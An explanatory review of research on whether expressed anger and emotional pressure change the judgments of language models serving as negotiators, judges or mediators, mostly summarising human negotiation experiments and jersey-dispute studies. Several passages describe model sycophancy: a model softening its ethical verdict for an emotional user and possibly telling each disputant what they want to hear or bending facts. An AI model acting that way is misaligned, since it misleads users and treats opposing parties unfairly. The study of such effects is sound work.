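# Whether Expressed Anger and Emotional Pressure Shift the Judgments of Language Models and AI Mediators

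## What counts as emotional pressure, and what it could change

Expressed anger is anger that a person shows in words, voice or face, whether or not the person feels it. Psychologists have studied its effect on negotiations for more than twenty years and have found that, under some conditions, it wins concessions from the other side. People now often express anger to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when they bring them complaints and quarrels. Researchers have also begun to test these models as mediators, third parties who help disputants agree but cannot impose an outcome. Whether angry disputants get more from such a mediator than calm ones do is an open question, partly because it is hard to decide what would count as getting more.

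*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) both use a standard case, a dispute over a basketball jersey. A buyer orders what he believes is a Kobe Bryant jersey for his sick nephew, but a different jersey arrives. The seller refuses a refund, saying the buyer misread the listing. Each then posts a bad review of the other.

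Suppose the buyer and seller take this dispute to an AI mediator and give it the same four facts: $75 paid, a plain jersey delivered, a refund refused, and two bad reviews. The seller states them calmly in four sentences. The buyer writes half of them in capitals and adds that he is disgusted and has never been so angry with a shop in his life. The mediator suggests a full refund. To find out whether the buyer's anger affected that suggestion, we would need to compare it with what the mediator suggests when the same buyer describes the same dispute calmly. Comparing the buyer with the seller isn't enough, because the buyer may simply have the better case.

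### What a fair test holds constant

Anger usually comes with other behavior. Someone who is furious about a jersey tends to write more, repeat the demand, find a screenshot of the listing that a calmer person might not have looked for, and reject the first compromise. Any of these could move a mediator, and some of them should, such as the screenshot, which is evidence. Refusing to accept less than a full refund is firmness, which may work even without anger. The term emotional pressure covers only expressed anger, frustration, distress or threats that could move a decision without adding facts or arguments. If the angry buyer in a test also has better evidence or takes a harder line, the test measures the combined effect, and nobody can tell which part caused it.

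*Are You Talking to Me?!* (Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck, 2008) shows how to separate the effect of expressed emotion from that of the offers that come with it. Each of 87 students at Leiden University played a seller of mobile phones and bargained over price, warranty and service contract with a buyer they believed was another participant. The buyer was a computer program that made a fixed sequence of offers. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the student saw a note about what the buyer meant to offer next. The notes differed between groups only in the sentence expressing emotion, such as "This offer makes me really angry" or "I am happy with this offer". Since every group received the same offers, any difference in what the students went on to demand must come from that sentence. However, the study had no neutral buyer, so it cannot show how much of the difference between the angry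 and happy conditions comes from anger helping the buyer and how much from happiness hurting the buyer.

Tests on language models often control for less. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had pairs of model-driven agents haggle over 350 consumer products, and gave each agent an emotion through its prompt, the written instructions a model receives before the exchange begins. The anger prompt named the emotion and then told the agent to respond firmly and resist aggressive discount requests, so an agent might hold out because of the anger or because of the instruction to be firm. Luca and colleagues also ran a version with the emotion alone and report consistent results. That helps but doesn't settle the matter, because the agent still chose its own offers, and a model that has learned from human text how angry people bargain may well bargain firmly without being told to.

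Anger can also show what someone cares about most, and this information is harder to remove. A buyer's anger about the money suggests that the refund matters more to them than an apology, which is useful to a mediator looking for a trade. Hale and Gratch removed much of this ambiguity by giving the mediator each side's priorities, as 100 points divided among the issues. A mediator with those numbers learns little more about priorities from anger, so favouring the angry side looks like yielding to pressure. Without the numbers, favouring that side could be a sensible response to what the anger suggests about its priorities.

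### Whom the anger is aimed at, and what a threat adds

The buyer's anger could have different targets. The most obvious is the seller, and even then it seems to matter whether he is angry at the offer or at the person who made it. In the phone experiment, some students read that the offer made the buyer angry and others that "this person" did. Compared with happiness about the same target, anger drew larger concessions when directed at the offer and smaller ones when directed at the person. Steinel and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that anger at an offer is a clue to what the buyer would accept, while anger at a person is mostly an insult.

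He might instead turn on the mediator and call it a useless machine that has taken the seller's side. That message contains nothing about the jersey, but it puts pressure directly on the mediator as it forms its judgment. Or he might be in a foul mood that isn't aimed at anyone in the conversation. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It kept a user's post the same word for word and varied only a background description of how the user had been feeling lately, with anger as one of the moods. The results therefore concern background mood, and the study did not test whether a model might respond differently to someone shouting at it or about an opponent.

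A threat attaches a consequence to a refusal, which a display of feeling alone does not. Krakovsky (2012), writing for Stanford's business school, describes experiments in which the angry counterpart complained that the offer "begins to seriously get on my nerves," while the threatening one wrote "Take it or leave it." People mostly threaten when they are angry, so the researchers had to separate the two on purpose. Even so, anger can itself convey a threat. Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues (2011), in *Hot or cold*, found that angry messages influenced negotiators through the threat they perceived in them.

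People can make threats with little emotion. In a sample dialogue from the jersey dispute, the seller warns that he will update his bad review unless the buyer accepts his terms, and the buyer answers that he will report the matter to the Attorney General. The seller learns from the buyer's threat that refusing has become riskier and that giving in might be prudent. But the threat has no bearing on what the listing promised, so a judge would be mistaken to rule for the buyer because of it.

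### Counterpart, decider, mediator

The seller and the judge respond to different things because they have different roles. A language model can take either role, or the mediator's.

A model that haggles over the price of phones is a counterpart, an opposing party with something of its own (or its owner's) to give up. Most research on counterparts concerns deal-making negotiation, which is bargaining over a new exchange with no prior grievance. Rakshit and colleagues point out that a buyer who can't agree with one car dealer can visit another. Each side usually hides its limit, the worst deal it would still accept. In the haggling study by Luca and colleagues, the buyer's limit was a budget and the seller's was the wholesale cost. If a seller paid $50 wholesale and a buyer has $40 to spend, no price suits both, and the talks should end in impasse, that is, without agreement. Luca and colleagues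 set the buyer's budget at 80% of the wholesale cost in half of their conditions, so impasse was the correct result in those.

Anger might work on a counterpart mainly because it can indicate the angry side's limit, the least it will accept. If the other side gets angry at an offer that looks fair, its limit may be higher than the negotiator thought, and a concession may be better than an impasse.

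Disputes start differently from deals. In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, Miller and Sarat (1981) say a dispute exists when someone makes a claim based on a grievance and the other party rejects all or part of it. If a car owner asks a dealer for a repair and the dealer fixes the car, there is no dispute. There is one if the dealer blames the owner's misuse, or offers to supply the parts only if the owner pays for the labour, because that rejects part of the claim. The parties to a dispute are already tied to each other, so they can't turn to a rival as easily as parties negotiating a deal can. Rakshit and colleagues analysed 2,025 simulated jersey disputes, of which 19% ended in impasse, compared with 3% in a collection of deal-making negotiations gathered with the same framework. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

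A decider (a judge, arbitrator or juror) rules on the outcome. It gives up nothing of its own and has no reason to guess at anyone's limit, so the explanation that fits a counterpart doesn't apply. Anger could still affect a decider in other ways, such as by making one account more believable or an injury seem more serious. Existing systems come close to this role but don't quite fill it. The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute services, runs an "AI Arbitrator" for construction cases. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, revises it if necessary, and finalizes the decision.

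A mediator has less power than either. Under the template statute that UNCITRAL (2018), the United Nations' trade-law commission, offers to national legislatures, a mediator must seek to treat the parties fairly and may propose a settlement at any stage, but cannot impose one. A mediator has no money at stake but needs both parties to agree, which gives anger a way to influence the outcome that it lacks in the other two roles. If the buyer seems ready to walk out, the easiest way to an agreement may be to press the calmer seller to concede. The seller can still refuse, unlike a party who loses before a judge. Whether AI mediators behave this way needs to be tested directly, because evidence that an angry customer gets a better deal from a sales bot, or fails to sway a model acting as judge, doesn't show how a model would mediate.

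Under the legal template, a mediator may not also arbitrate the parties' dispute unless they agree otherwise. A chatbot has no such barrier, so it can act as a decider when a user asks who was right about the jersey, then as a mediator one message later when the user asks for a compromise.

### Tone, verdict and settlement

Much of the worry about emotional users and language models concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its stated judgment to the person it is addressing. Li and colleagues give the example of a juror who recognised the defendant as a jerk from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury during deliberations. They first presented the story as a third party's account to get the model's independent evaluation, which was that the conduct was highly unethical. When they presented the same text as the user's own story, the model's judgment was milder, though its response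 still noted that jurors should be impartial. When they also included a note that the user had been feeling sad lately, the response described satisfaction with the outcome as understandable. They call it evasive sycophancy when a model withholds a critical judgment by taking no position, without endorsing the user.

That example has one user and no opposing party. In mediation, any judgment fitted to the buyer is also a judgment against the seller, who may be reading it. But the UNCITRAL template lets a mediator talk to each party separately, so a sycophantic model could tell each of them what they would like to hear.

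For the furious buyer of the jersey, quite different things might change:

- The tone of the reply. The mediator might open with two sentences about how upsetting this must be. That may be good practice, and it may keep him talking, but a warmer tone alone is not a gain. He has no more money than before.
- Its factual accuracy. The seller in the sample dialogue insisted that a real Bryant jersey would cost at least $3,900. If the mediator knows roughly what such jerseys sell for, and gives an angry buyer a more convenient figure than it would give a calm one, the rest of the bargaining rests on an error.
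- The verdict, meaning the judgment about who was in the wrong. Li and colleagues scored this separately from politeness and empathy, because a model can be very gentle and still tell a user that he behaved badly. A verdict need not bind anyone. The American Arbitration Association (2026) also sells a simulator that produces a non-binding decision from one party's submissions alone.
- The proposed settlement. This can move while the verdict stays put, as when a mediator thinks the buyer misread the listing and suggests a partial refund anyway, to calm him down.
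- The final settlement, which is whatever both parties accept.

For the last two, Hale and Gratch supply a way of counting. A disputant's score is the sum, over all issues, of the weight that the disputant gave the issue times the level achieved on it:

$$U_a = \sum_i w_{i,a}\,\ell_{i,a}$$

Here $w_{i,a}$ is the number of points out of 100 that party $a$ gave to issue $i$, and $\ell_{i,a}$ runs from 0 (the worst result for that party) to 1 (the best). The buyer in their experiment gave 57 points to a refund, 16 to getting the seller's review removed, and the rest to keeping his own review up and getting an apology. The average seller gave about 39 to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed.

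Suppose a deal removes both reviews, includes no apology and has the seller refund half the money. The buyer scores 44.5 and the average seller about 50. If the mediator instead proposes a full refund only because the buyer wrote in capitals, and the seller accepts, the buyer's score rises to 73 and the seller's falls to about 30. Joint points, the sum of both scores, rise from roughly 94 to 103 because the refund is worth more to this buyer than to this seller. A study of whether anger benefits the person expressing it should therefore report each side's score separately, since joint points alone would show an improvement and hide the seller's loss.

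A mediator's proposal can also fail to settle a dispute. In one of the mediated disputes that Hale and Gratch print, a human mediator suggested a refund in exchange for the jersey, and the seller replied that he would "absolutely" give one. The buyer agreed to return the jersey but would not apologise unless the seller admitted his mistake. The seller said he didn't negotiate with customers like this, and the dispute ended in a walk-away, which scored zero for both.

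## Experiments on anger between human negotiators

Much of the evidence that anger can win concessions comes from experiments in which two people bargain with no third party present. Three experiments at the University of Amsterdam became the model for later ones. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead published them in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), and Van Kleef describes them more fully in his thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004).

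The experiments tested two competing predictions. One was that anger is contagious, so a negotiator facing an angry opponent becomes angry too and refuses to concede. The other was that the negotiator takes the anger as a sign that the opponent won't give way, and concedes to avoid losing the deal.

### The phone sale

In the first experiment, 128 students each sold a consignment of mobile phones to a computer program posing as another student. Each seller had a chart showing how many points every outcome was worth, with up to 400 for the price, which ranged from $110 to $150, up to 240 for a short service contract and up to 120 for a short warranty. Sellers could not see the buyer's chart. Their points were converted into tickets for a lottery with a prize of about $40, but only sellers who reached an agreement could enter, which gave them a reason to settle as well as to hold out for more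 points. Steinel and colleagues later adapted this task.

The buyer's first offer was worth 110 points to the seller and the sixth was worth 285, after which the experimenters stopped the talks. As in the later study, the seller read three notes during the talks about what the buyer meant to offer next. For one group the notes also expressed anger ("This is really getting on my nerves"), for another they expressed happiness, and for a third they contained only the intended offers. Sellers believed that the buyer didn't know they could read these notes. This was meant to make the anger look genuine, since the buyer would have had no reason to fake it.

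Sellers demanded an average of 490 points from the angry buyer over the six rounds, 540 from the neutral one and 553 from the happy one. The 50-point difference between the angry and neutral buyers equals one $5 step on the price scale. Demands started at about the same level in all three groups and diverged as the talks went on. From the first round to the last, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points for the angry buyer, 173 for the neutral buyer and 122 for the happy buyer.

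The neutral group helps show how much of the gap between anger and happiness is due to anger, a question the study by Steinel and colleagues had to leave open. Anger accounts for most of the gap in average demands (50 of 63 points) but less than half of the gap in points conceded between the first and last rounds (37 of 88). The rest of the gap in concessions arose because participants conceded less to the happy buyer than to the neutral one.

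Anger was contagious, but sellers still conceded more to the angry buyer. They reported feeling angrier than sellers who faced the neutral buyer (3.16 against 2.48 on a five-point scale) and had a much worse impression of the buyer (1.68 against 2.75). Van Kleef grants that the task may exaggerate the effect, because sellers had little to look at besides the offers and the notes. He adds that emotion may have a stronger effect face to face, where people can see and hear it.

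### Anger as a clue to the limit

In Van Kleef's explanation, sellers used the buyer's anger to estimate the buyer's limit, a process negotiation researchers call tracking. A "high" limit in this literature means a demanding one, so a buyer with a high limit will pay only a low price. When the buyer gets angry at an offer, the seller infers that the offer is close to or beyond the buyer's limit. Holding out then seems more likely to end in impasse, so the seller lowers the demand.

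A small example shows when this should work. A seller would part with a phone for $110 and is choosing between asking $120 and asking $140. She thinks the buyer can pay either up to $120 or up to $140, and she puts the chance of the larger figure at *q*. Asking $120 is safe and gains her $10. Asking $140 gains her $30 if the buyer can pay it and nothing if he can't. On average, then, she does better by holding out when

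$$30q > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Suppose she starts by thinking *q* is 3/4. Holding out is worth $22.50 on average, so she asks for $140. The buyer replies that this makes him really angry, and she lowers *q* to 1/4. Holding out is now worth only $7.50, so she drops her price to $120. If the buyer could have paid $140, his anger has saved him $20. If his anger had lowered her estimate only to 1/2, she would have kept asking for $140.

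If the buyer had already raised his offer to $125 before losing his temper, the seller could rule out a limit of $120. Since she assumes his limit is either $120 or $140, she would know he could pay $140, and his anger would give her no further information about his limit. Van Kleef makes the same point in terms of motivation, arguing that negotiators have little need to study an opponent's mood when the opponent's large concessions already make a good settlement look likely.

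The second experiment tested this with 103 students and a similar sale in which each of three issues was worth up to 280 points. The buyer was either angry or happy, and conceded one, two or three steps per round. Afterwards the sellers estimated the buyer's limit on a scale from 1 to 15.

| Buyer's concessions | Points given up to angry buyer | Points given up to happy buyer | Estimated limit, angry buyer | Estimated limit, happy buyer |
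|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 240 | 73 | 8.98 | 7.17 |
| Moderate | 219 | 146 | 8.38 | 8.06 |
| Large | 208 | 166 | 7.50 | 7.38 |

When the buyer made only small concessions, sellers thought the angry buyer had the higher limit and conceded more than three times as much to that buyer as to the happy one. Adjusting for their estimates of the limit reduced the standardized coefficient for emotion in this group from 0.57 to 0.34, so those estimates account for only part of the effect. When the buyer made large concessions, the effects of anger and happiness did not differ significantly.

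Anger may still have had an effect at that point. A gap of 42 points remained, and with about 15 sellers in each cell, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The gap narrowed mainly because sellers gave more to a happy buyer who was generous, while what they gave to an angry buyer fell only from 240 to 208. The experiment had no neutral buyer, so we can't tell how much anger itself was still adding.

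The seller can make the tracking calculation without feeling anything. A program that estimates what each side would accept could make the same inference, and so could a mediator looking for a proposal that both sides will sign.

### Open anger and leaked anger

Unlike the buyer in the first two experiments, most angry people know that the other side can hear them. In the third experiment, with 77 students, the buyer also sent messages knowing that the seller would read them. A seller could get a private note showing that the buyer was angry or happy, and an open message expressing the same emotion or the opposite one. One angry message began "This is a ridiculous offer."

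When buyers sent happy messages, the earlier result recurred, with sellers demanding 465 points from a privately angry buyer and 541 from a privately happy one. When the messages were angry, the buyer's private feelings made no difference (532 and 522). Privately angry buyers who sent happy messages therefore did best. Buyers who sent angry messages did hardly better than privately happy buyers who sent happy ones.

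Van Kleef attributes this to fear. Sellers who got angry messages reported more fear (2.91 against 1.51 on a five-point scale), and he argues that it distracted them from what the notes revealed. He also considers whether sellers saw the open anger as a bluff, which would explain why they resisted a buyer who was happy in private and angry in public. But it doesn't explain why they demanded more from a buyer who was angry both in private and in public than from one who was angry only in private.

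The experiments people usually cite as evidence that expressing anger helps negotiators mostly show that negotiators benefit when the other side learns they are angry. Other researchers have since obtained concessions with openly expressed anger. In *Get mad and get more than even*, Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006) had negotiators display anger face to face.

### Two routes from the same anger

Van Kleef later turned these findings into a general theory called emotions as social information. In *Longer-term consequences of anger expression in negotiation*, Van Kleef and De Dreu (2010) explain that, under this theory, an emotional expression can change an observer's behavior in two ways. First, the observer infers that the angry person is tough and has a demanding limit, which favors conceding. Second, the observer reacts emotionally. Anger tends to make people angry in return, and if they also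 think they were treated unfairly, they may want to get even, which favors retaliation.

According to the theory, inference tends to have the stronger effect when the anger seems appropriate and the observer is motivated to think about what it means. *Anger in social conflict* (Van Kleef, van Dijk and colleagues, 2008) reviews several tests of the second condition. Negotiators with plenty of time conceded more to an angry opponent, but those under heavy time pressure paid little attention to the opponent's mood and didn't react to it. People with a strong general desire to reach conclusions quickly were also unaffected. Conceding to anger therefore seems to take some thought rather than happening automatically.

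One worry about the theory is that it can explain almost any result after the fact, because it includes one route to concession and another to retaliation. A convincing test requires researchers to state beforehand which route should dominate, and to measure the observer's inferences as well as the outcome.

### The average effect

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, combined 185 results from 67 papers, covering 15,462 people. Not all of the papers were about bargaining, but 23 of the results compared concessions to an angry person with concessions to a neutral one. On average, anger raised concessions by 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.48). Compared with happiness, anger raised them by 0.57 standard deviations. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and adjusting for this lowered the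 two estimates to 0.26 and 0.41.

An effect of 0.31 is modest. A randomly chosen person who faced an angry counterpart would have conceded more than one who faced a neutral counterpart about 59% of the time, assuming concessions follow a bell curve. The results also vary a lot between studies. Chance accounts for only about a third of this variation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular negotiation.

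The harm to the angry person's standing is larger. Compared with neutral expression, anger worsened people's attitudes toward the person expressing it by 0.91 standard deviations. It also increased their sense of unfairness by 0.52 and their desire for revenge by 0.59, though the revenge figure is based on only five results.

### Whether the recipient can walk away

Sinaceur and Tiedens predicted that expressing anger would help only against people with poor alternatives to a deal. They tested this with a written scenario and a face-to-face negotiation in which they told one person to display either anger or no emotion. Recipients with few alternatives, but not those with many, conceded more to an angry counterpart, apparently because the counterpart seemed tougher. A summary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a job negotiation in which the candidate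 who gave way thought no other jobs were available.

The phone example shows why this makes sense. Suppose the seller has a second buyer waiting who will pay $118. If the talks with the first buyer fail, she still gains $8, so she should hold out for $140 when

$$30q + 8(1-q) > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

Anger that lowers *q* from 3/4 to 1/4 no longer makes her concede, even though she draws the same conclusion from it about the buyer's limit.

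Power is probably the best supported of all the conditions. Van Kleef and colleagues describe five studies in the Netherlands and Italy, with students, managers and members of the general public. They defined power as having many alternatives, having one very good alternative, having the support of management, or holding a senior position. Under each definition, anger swayed the weaker party but not the stronger one. In the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, anger raised concessions by 0.88 standard deviations when the recipient had little power and had almost no effect (−0.03) when the recipient had a lot. When the angry person had little power, concessions fell by 0.65 standard deviations. However, each of these estimates combines only two or three results.

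### What the anger is about

Steinel and colleagues found a large reversal between anger at an offer and anger at a person. Sellers demanded 499 points from a buyer who was angry at their offer and 571 from one who was happy with it. When the buyer's emotion was directed at them personally, they demanded 582 from the angry buyer and 528 from the happy one. Changing "this offer" to "this person", and making similar changes in the later notes, raised sellers' demands of the angry buyer by 83 points, more than the difference between anger and happiness in the first of the 2004 experiments.

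The sellers' estimates of the buyer's limit fit the inference account. Sellers thought a buyer who was angry at the offer had a higher limit than one who was happy with it (5.00 against 4.53 on a nine-point scale), and adjusting for these estimates removed the effect of emotion on demands. When the buyer was angry at the seller, the estimates didn't differ reliably. The evidence that personal anger backfires is a little weaker than the evidence that anger at an offer works, because the 54-point difference is significant in one test but not in the comparisons in the table of means.

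The effect of anger can also depend on what the negotiation is about. Harinck and Van Kleef (2012) compared conflicts over interests, such as money, with conflicts over values, such as beliefs about what is right. Wang and colleagues list figures under Harinck's name that match this comparison. In a conflict over values, anger raised the average rating of unfairness from 3.32 to 4.38. In a conflict over interests, it made almost no difference (3.63 without anger, 3.58 with it). Anger also raised the wish to retaliate from 1.78 to 2.31 in the conflict over values and slightly lowered it in the conflict over interests, but this second finding is weak evidence because each group had 17 people. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* similarly predicted that an opponent's anger would make people think harder about their sacred values, which they refuse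 to trade off, and so concede very little.

Both findings matter for complaints and quarrels because an angry customer often attacks the person as well as the offer, and often believes a principle is at stake, not only money.

### Faked anger and angry programs

Negotiators seem to care whether a counterpart's anger is real. Côté and colleagues (2013) found that people made higher demands of a counterpart who faked anger than of one who showed no emotion, and attributed this to a loss of trust. Wang and colleagues list an experiment under Côté's name in which trust ratings averaged 4.29 among 65 people who saw an angry counterpart and 5.26 among 65 who saw a neutral one. Tng and Au (2014) found that people concede to anger only if they believe it is sincere.

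Faking anger also has drawbacks for the person doing it. *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* found, across two online studies and one face-to-face study, that negotiators who pretended to be angry felt guilty about it, thought less of themselves, and were less satisfied with the negotiation as a whole.

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) had people negotiate with computer agents that expressed anger, happiness or neither, in text or through a face on the screen. The participants knew that the agents were programs but still conceded more to the angry ones than to the happy ones. This is hard to reconcile with the findings on sincerity if what matters is whether the other side really feels the emotion. It is easier to explain if people treated the expressed emotion as information about what the agent would accept, since a program can have a limit on what it will accept without having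 feelings.

### Culture and intensity

Whether anger seems appropriate depends partly on local norms. In the first two studies of *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations*, a hypothetical scenario and a computer-mediated negotiation, anger increased concessions from European Americans and reduced them from Asians and Asian Americans. In a third study, the researchers presented anger as appropriate to the situation, and Asian and Asian American negotiators conceded more, which suggests the difference comes from norms about when anger is acceptable. Wang and colleagues found the same split when they combined studies. The average effect was 0.33 in Western samples and −0.13 in Eastern ones, though the Eastern figure comes from four results and could easily be zero.

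More anger isn't necessarily better for the person expressing it. *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays*, from Neuroscience News, reprints the abstract of two studies with 396 people in total. Moderate anger won larger concessions than no anger, but concessions did not keep rising as the anger grew stronger. Most of the earlier experiments tested only one level of anger, so they couldn't have detected this.

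### After the deal

In *Beyond negotiated outcomes* (Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef, 2012), negotiators with equal power openly conceded to an angry opponent and then secretly sabotaged that opponent. Feelings of mistreatment explained the sabotage. In a second experiment, weaker negotiators conceded more to powerful opponents who expressed anger, and they too retaliated covertly. If only the offers had been recorded, the anger would have looked successful. Both of the theory's routes seem to have operated in the same people, leading them to concede because of what they inferred from the anger and to retaliate because they resented it.

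Van Kleef and De Dreu studied what happens when the two sides meet again. They had 74 students go through the phone sale with an angry or a neutral buyer, and then negotiate a sale of computers in which the buyer showed no emotion. Half were told that this was the same buyer and half that it was a different one. A seller could earn at most 50 points in the second sale. Sellers facing the same buyer demanded 32.1 points if that buyer had been angry before and 38.3 if not. Sellers facing a new buyer demanded 36.2 in both cases. The sellers still disliked the angry buyer, but they didn't retaliate by demanding more. They assumed that the buyer would be tough again, and their estimates of the buyer's limit accounted for the lower demands.

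In a second experiment, Van Kleef and De Dreu had some of the angry counterparts apologize. The apology improved people's impressions of the counterpart and made them more willing to deal with that person again. In the bargaining itself, people who generally care about joint outcomes responded cooperatively to the apology, but people who mainly look after themselves took the opportunity to compete harder.

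The situations differed, which may explain why these results look inconsistent with the sabotage. The sellers who met the same buyer again could punish that buyer only by demanding more, which would have put their own deal at risk. They also could not choose whom to negotiate with. Expressing anger may do a negotiator more harm when others have that choice. *Get Angry, Get Out* concerns negotiations among three or more parties, where some can form a coalition and exclude others. According to Van Kleef and De Dreu, people in coalition negotiations formed a negative impression of parties who expressed anger in words, and left them out of the coalition because of it.

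## Anger in human disputes and before human third parties

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to argue that anger can win concessions in a deal but tends to provoke escalation in a dispute. The phone sellers in the Amsterdam experiments had done nothing to the buyer before the talks began. In the jersey dispute, however, the buyer thinks the seller cheated him, and the seller thinks the buyer is making it up.

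Blame probably explains much of this difference. People tend to feel angry when they hold someone else responsible for their misfortune, so the jersey buyer's anger comes across as an accusation. If the jersey seller pays a refund, he may seem to admit that his listing was misleading, whereas a phone seller can lower her price without admitting anything. The anger may also reveal less about the buyer's limit, since a buyer who thinks he was cheated is likely to be angry whatever he would settle for.

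Disputants also attack each other's standing. In one dialogue from Hale and colleagues, the buyer accuses the seller of fraud and of changing the website after the sale. The seller threatens to warn other sellers about the buyer, then offers to take down one bad review if the buyer takes down the other. The buyer tells the seller to go screw himself, the seller calls the buyer a liar and a thief, and they don't reach an agreement.

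How people react to such attacks may depend on their culture, and Hale and colleagues use a theory that distinguishes three kinds. In dignity cultures, typically Western, people see their worth as inherent and may shrug off an insult. In honor cultures, which the theory associates with the Middle East and South America, people must claim and defend their worth, so an insult may provoke open anger. In face cultures, typically East Asian, a person's worth depends on the regard of others, but retaliation would damage it further, so people may stop showing emotion.

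### Anger in real disputes on eBay

Friedman, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*, noted that little direct evidence showed that anger prevents people from settling disputes. They looked for such evidence in the records of SquareTrade, a company that handled complaints between eBay users. If the users couldn't settle a complaint themselves, the one who had filed it could pay $15 for a mediator. The parties then stopped communicating directly, and the mediator proposed a resolution that each could accept by clicking a button.

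SquareTrade had 681 such cases in the period Friedman and colleagues studied. They excluded 217 in which the users only wanted to change a rating, 93 in which the other party never replied, and 16 with an unclear outcome. Of the remaining 355, 42% ended in a settlement. Because the study left out cases with no reply, it would miss the effect if angry complaints discouraged some people from replying.

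They measured anger with a program that calculates the percentage of words expressing it, such as "hate" and "pissed," in each side's opening comments, written before the mediator became involved. On average, 0.28% of the filer's words and 0.38% of the respondent's expressed anger. The measure is crude because it can't pick up sarcasm or capital letters, and it would presumably count "I'd hate to leave bad feedback" as anger.

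Angrier filers were less likely to get a settlement, but the correlation was only −0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in whether cases settled. The correlation between the filer's anger and the respondent's was much stronger, at 0.49. Once Friedman and colleagues took the respondent's anger into account, the filer's anger no longer helped predict settlement. They conclude that the filer's anger makes settlement less likely by provoking an angry reply. The filer's anger did not significantly reduce the chance that the respondent would suggest a way to resolve the dispute.

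The two sides' anger could also be correlated because a particularly bad transaction infuriated both people. Friedman and colleagues checked whether the amount of money, the respondent's reputation or a quarrel over ratings explained the correlation, and found that none did. However, they had no measure of how badly either person had behaved.

The exception to the general pattern involved respondents with poor reputations, who had more to lose from another bad rating. Friedman and colleagues measured reputation as the ratio of negative and neutral ratings to positive ones. In their model, the filer's anger changes the log-odds of settlement by

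$$(-0.49 + 12.03\,R)\,A$$

where $A$ is the percentage of angry words and $R$ is the respondent's ratio of bad ratings, each measured as a difference from its average. When the respondent's ratio is one standard deviation (0.10) above average, the effect of each additional percentage point of angry words is +0.72, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When it is one standard deviation below average, the effect is −1.69.

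The second figure overstates the harm because it assumes a respondent one standard deviation below the average ratio. That average was only 0.04, so such a respondent would have a negative ratio, which is impossible. For a respondent with no bad ratings, $R$ is −0.04 and the effect is about −0.97, so each additional percentage point of angry words reduces the odds of settlement by about 62%. A full point is more than three times what the average filer used.

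Anger therefore seems to hurt the chance of settlement when the respondent has a good reputation, and to do no clear harm when the respondent has a bad one. This resembles the finding that anger works better on weaker counterparts in deal negotiations, but the evidence from disputes doesn't show that anger helps. Friedman and colleagues also offer the alternative explanation that respondents with bad reputations may have known they were partly to blame and so been readier to settle.

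The study measured only whether the parties settled, so its data would not show whether angry filers who settled got larger refunds than calm ones.

### What happened in the jersey disputes

Hale and colleagues recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries for the KODIS corpus, a collection of simulated disputes over the jersey. Some participants argued with GPT-4 when no human partner was available, but the 2,025 disputes Rakshit and colleagues analysed were all between people. Buyers and sellers read different accounts of the sale so that they would disagree about both the facts and the remedy. They had to exchange at least eight messages before either could make a formal offer or walk away.

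Participants earned $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $3, based on how many of their own 100 points they achieved. Anyone whose dispute ended in impasse got a fixed bonus of $0.70, worth about 23 points, so walking away sometimes paid more than settling. For example, the buyer in the mediation experiment described earlier gave only 16 points to having the seller's review removed. That buyer would earn a bonus of $0.48 by agreeing to remove both reviews with no refund or apology, and $0.70 by walking away.

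Participants rated how much frustration each side had expressed, and Rakshit and colleagues averaged the ratings for each pair. In the quarter of disputes with the most frustration, 33% ended in impasse, compared with 6% in the quarter with the least.

A language model, GPT-4o, also labeled the emotions in each message. Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the dispute was later resolved. In disputes that ended in impasse, sellers responded with anger and buyers became angrier still. In those that ended in agreement, sellers mostly stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. These sellers also showed more compassion at the start, and buyers tended to return it.

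This looks like the same exchange of anger that Friedman and colleagues found on eBay, and here it can be followed message by message. But nobody assigned sellers to stay calm or get angry. A seller who was already willing to give a refund had less reason to get angry and was also more likely to reach an agreement, so some of the difference may come from what sellers were prepared to offer.

### What the emotions predicted

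Rakshit and colleagues report that the emotions GPT-4o recognised explained over 40% of the variance in some measures of how participants felt about the dispute. Participants used four scales afterwards to rate their result, the fairness of the process, their feelings about the other person, and their feelings about themselves, including whether they had lost face.

For 406 of the disputes, Rakshit and colleagues averaged each emotion over the whole conversation and used these averages to predict the ratings. The share of variance explained is

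$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_j$ is a participant's rating, $\hat{y}_j$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average rating. An $R^2$ of 0.40 means that the squared errors are 40% smaller than they would be if one simply guessed the average for everyone.

The share of variance explained was highest, close to one half, for buyers' feelings about the process and about the seller, and averaged 27% across all four scales. In an earlier study of deal-making, recognised anger explained about 5% of the variance in satisfaction with the agreement. That study used an older program to recognise emotions. Rakshit and colleagues found that the emotions the same program recognised in the jersey disputes explained only 11% of the variance, so part of the improvement comes from better recognition.

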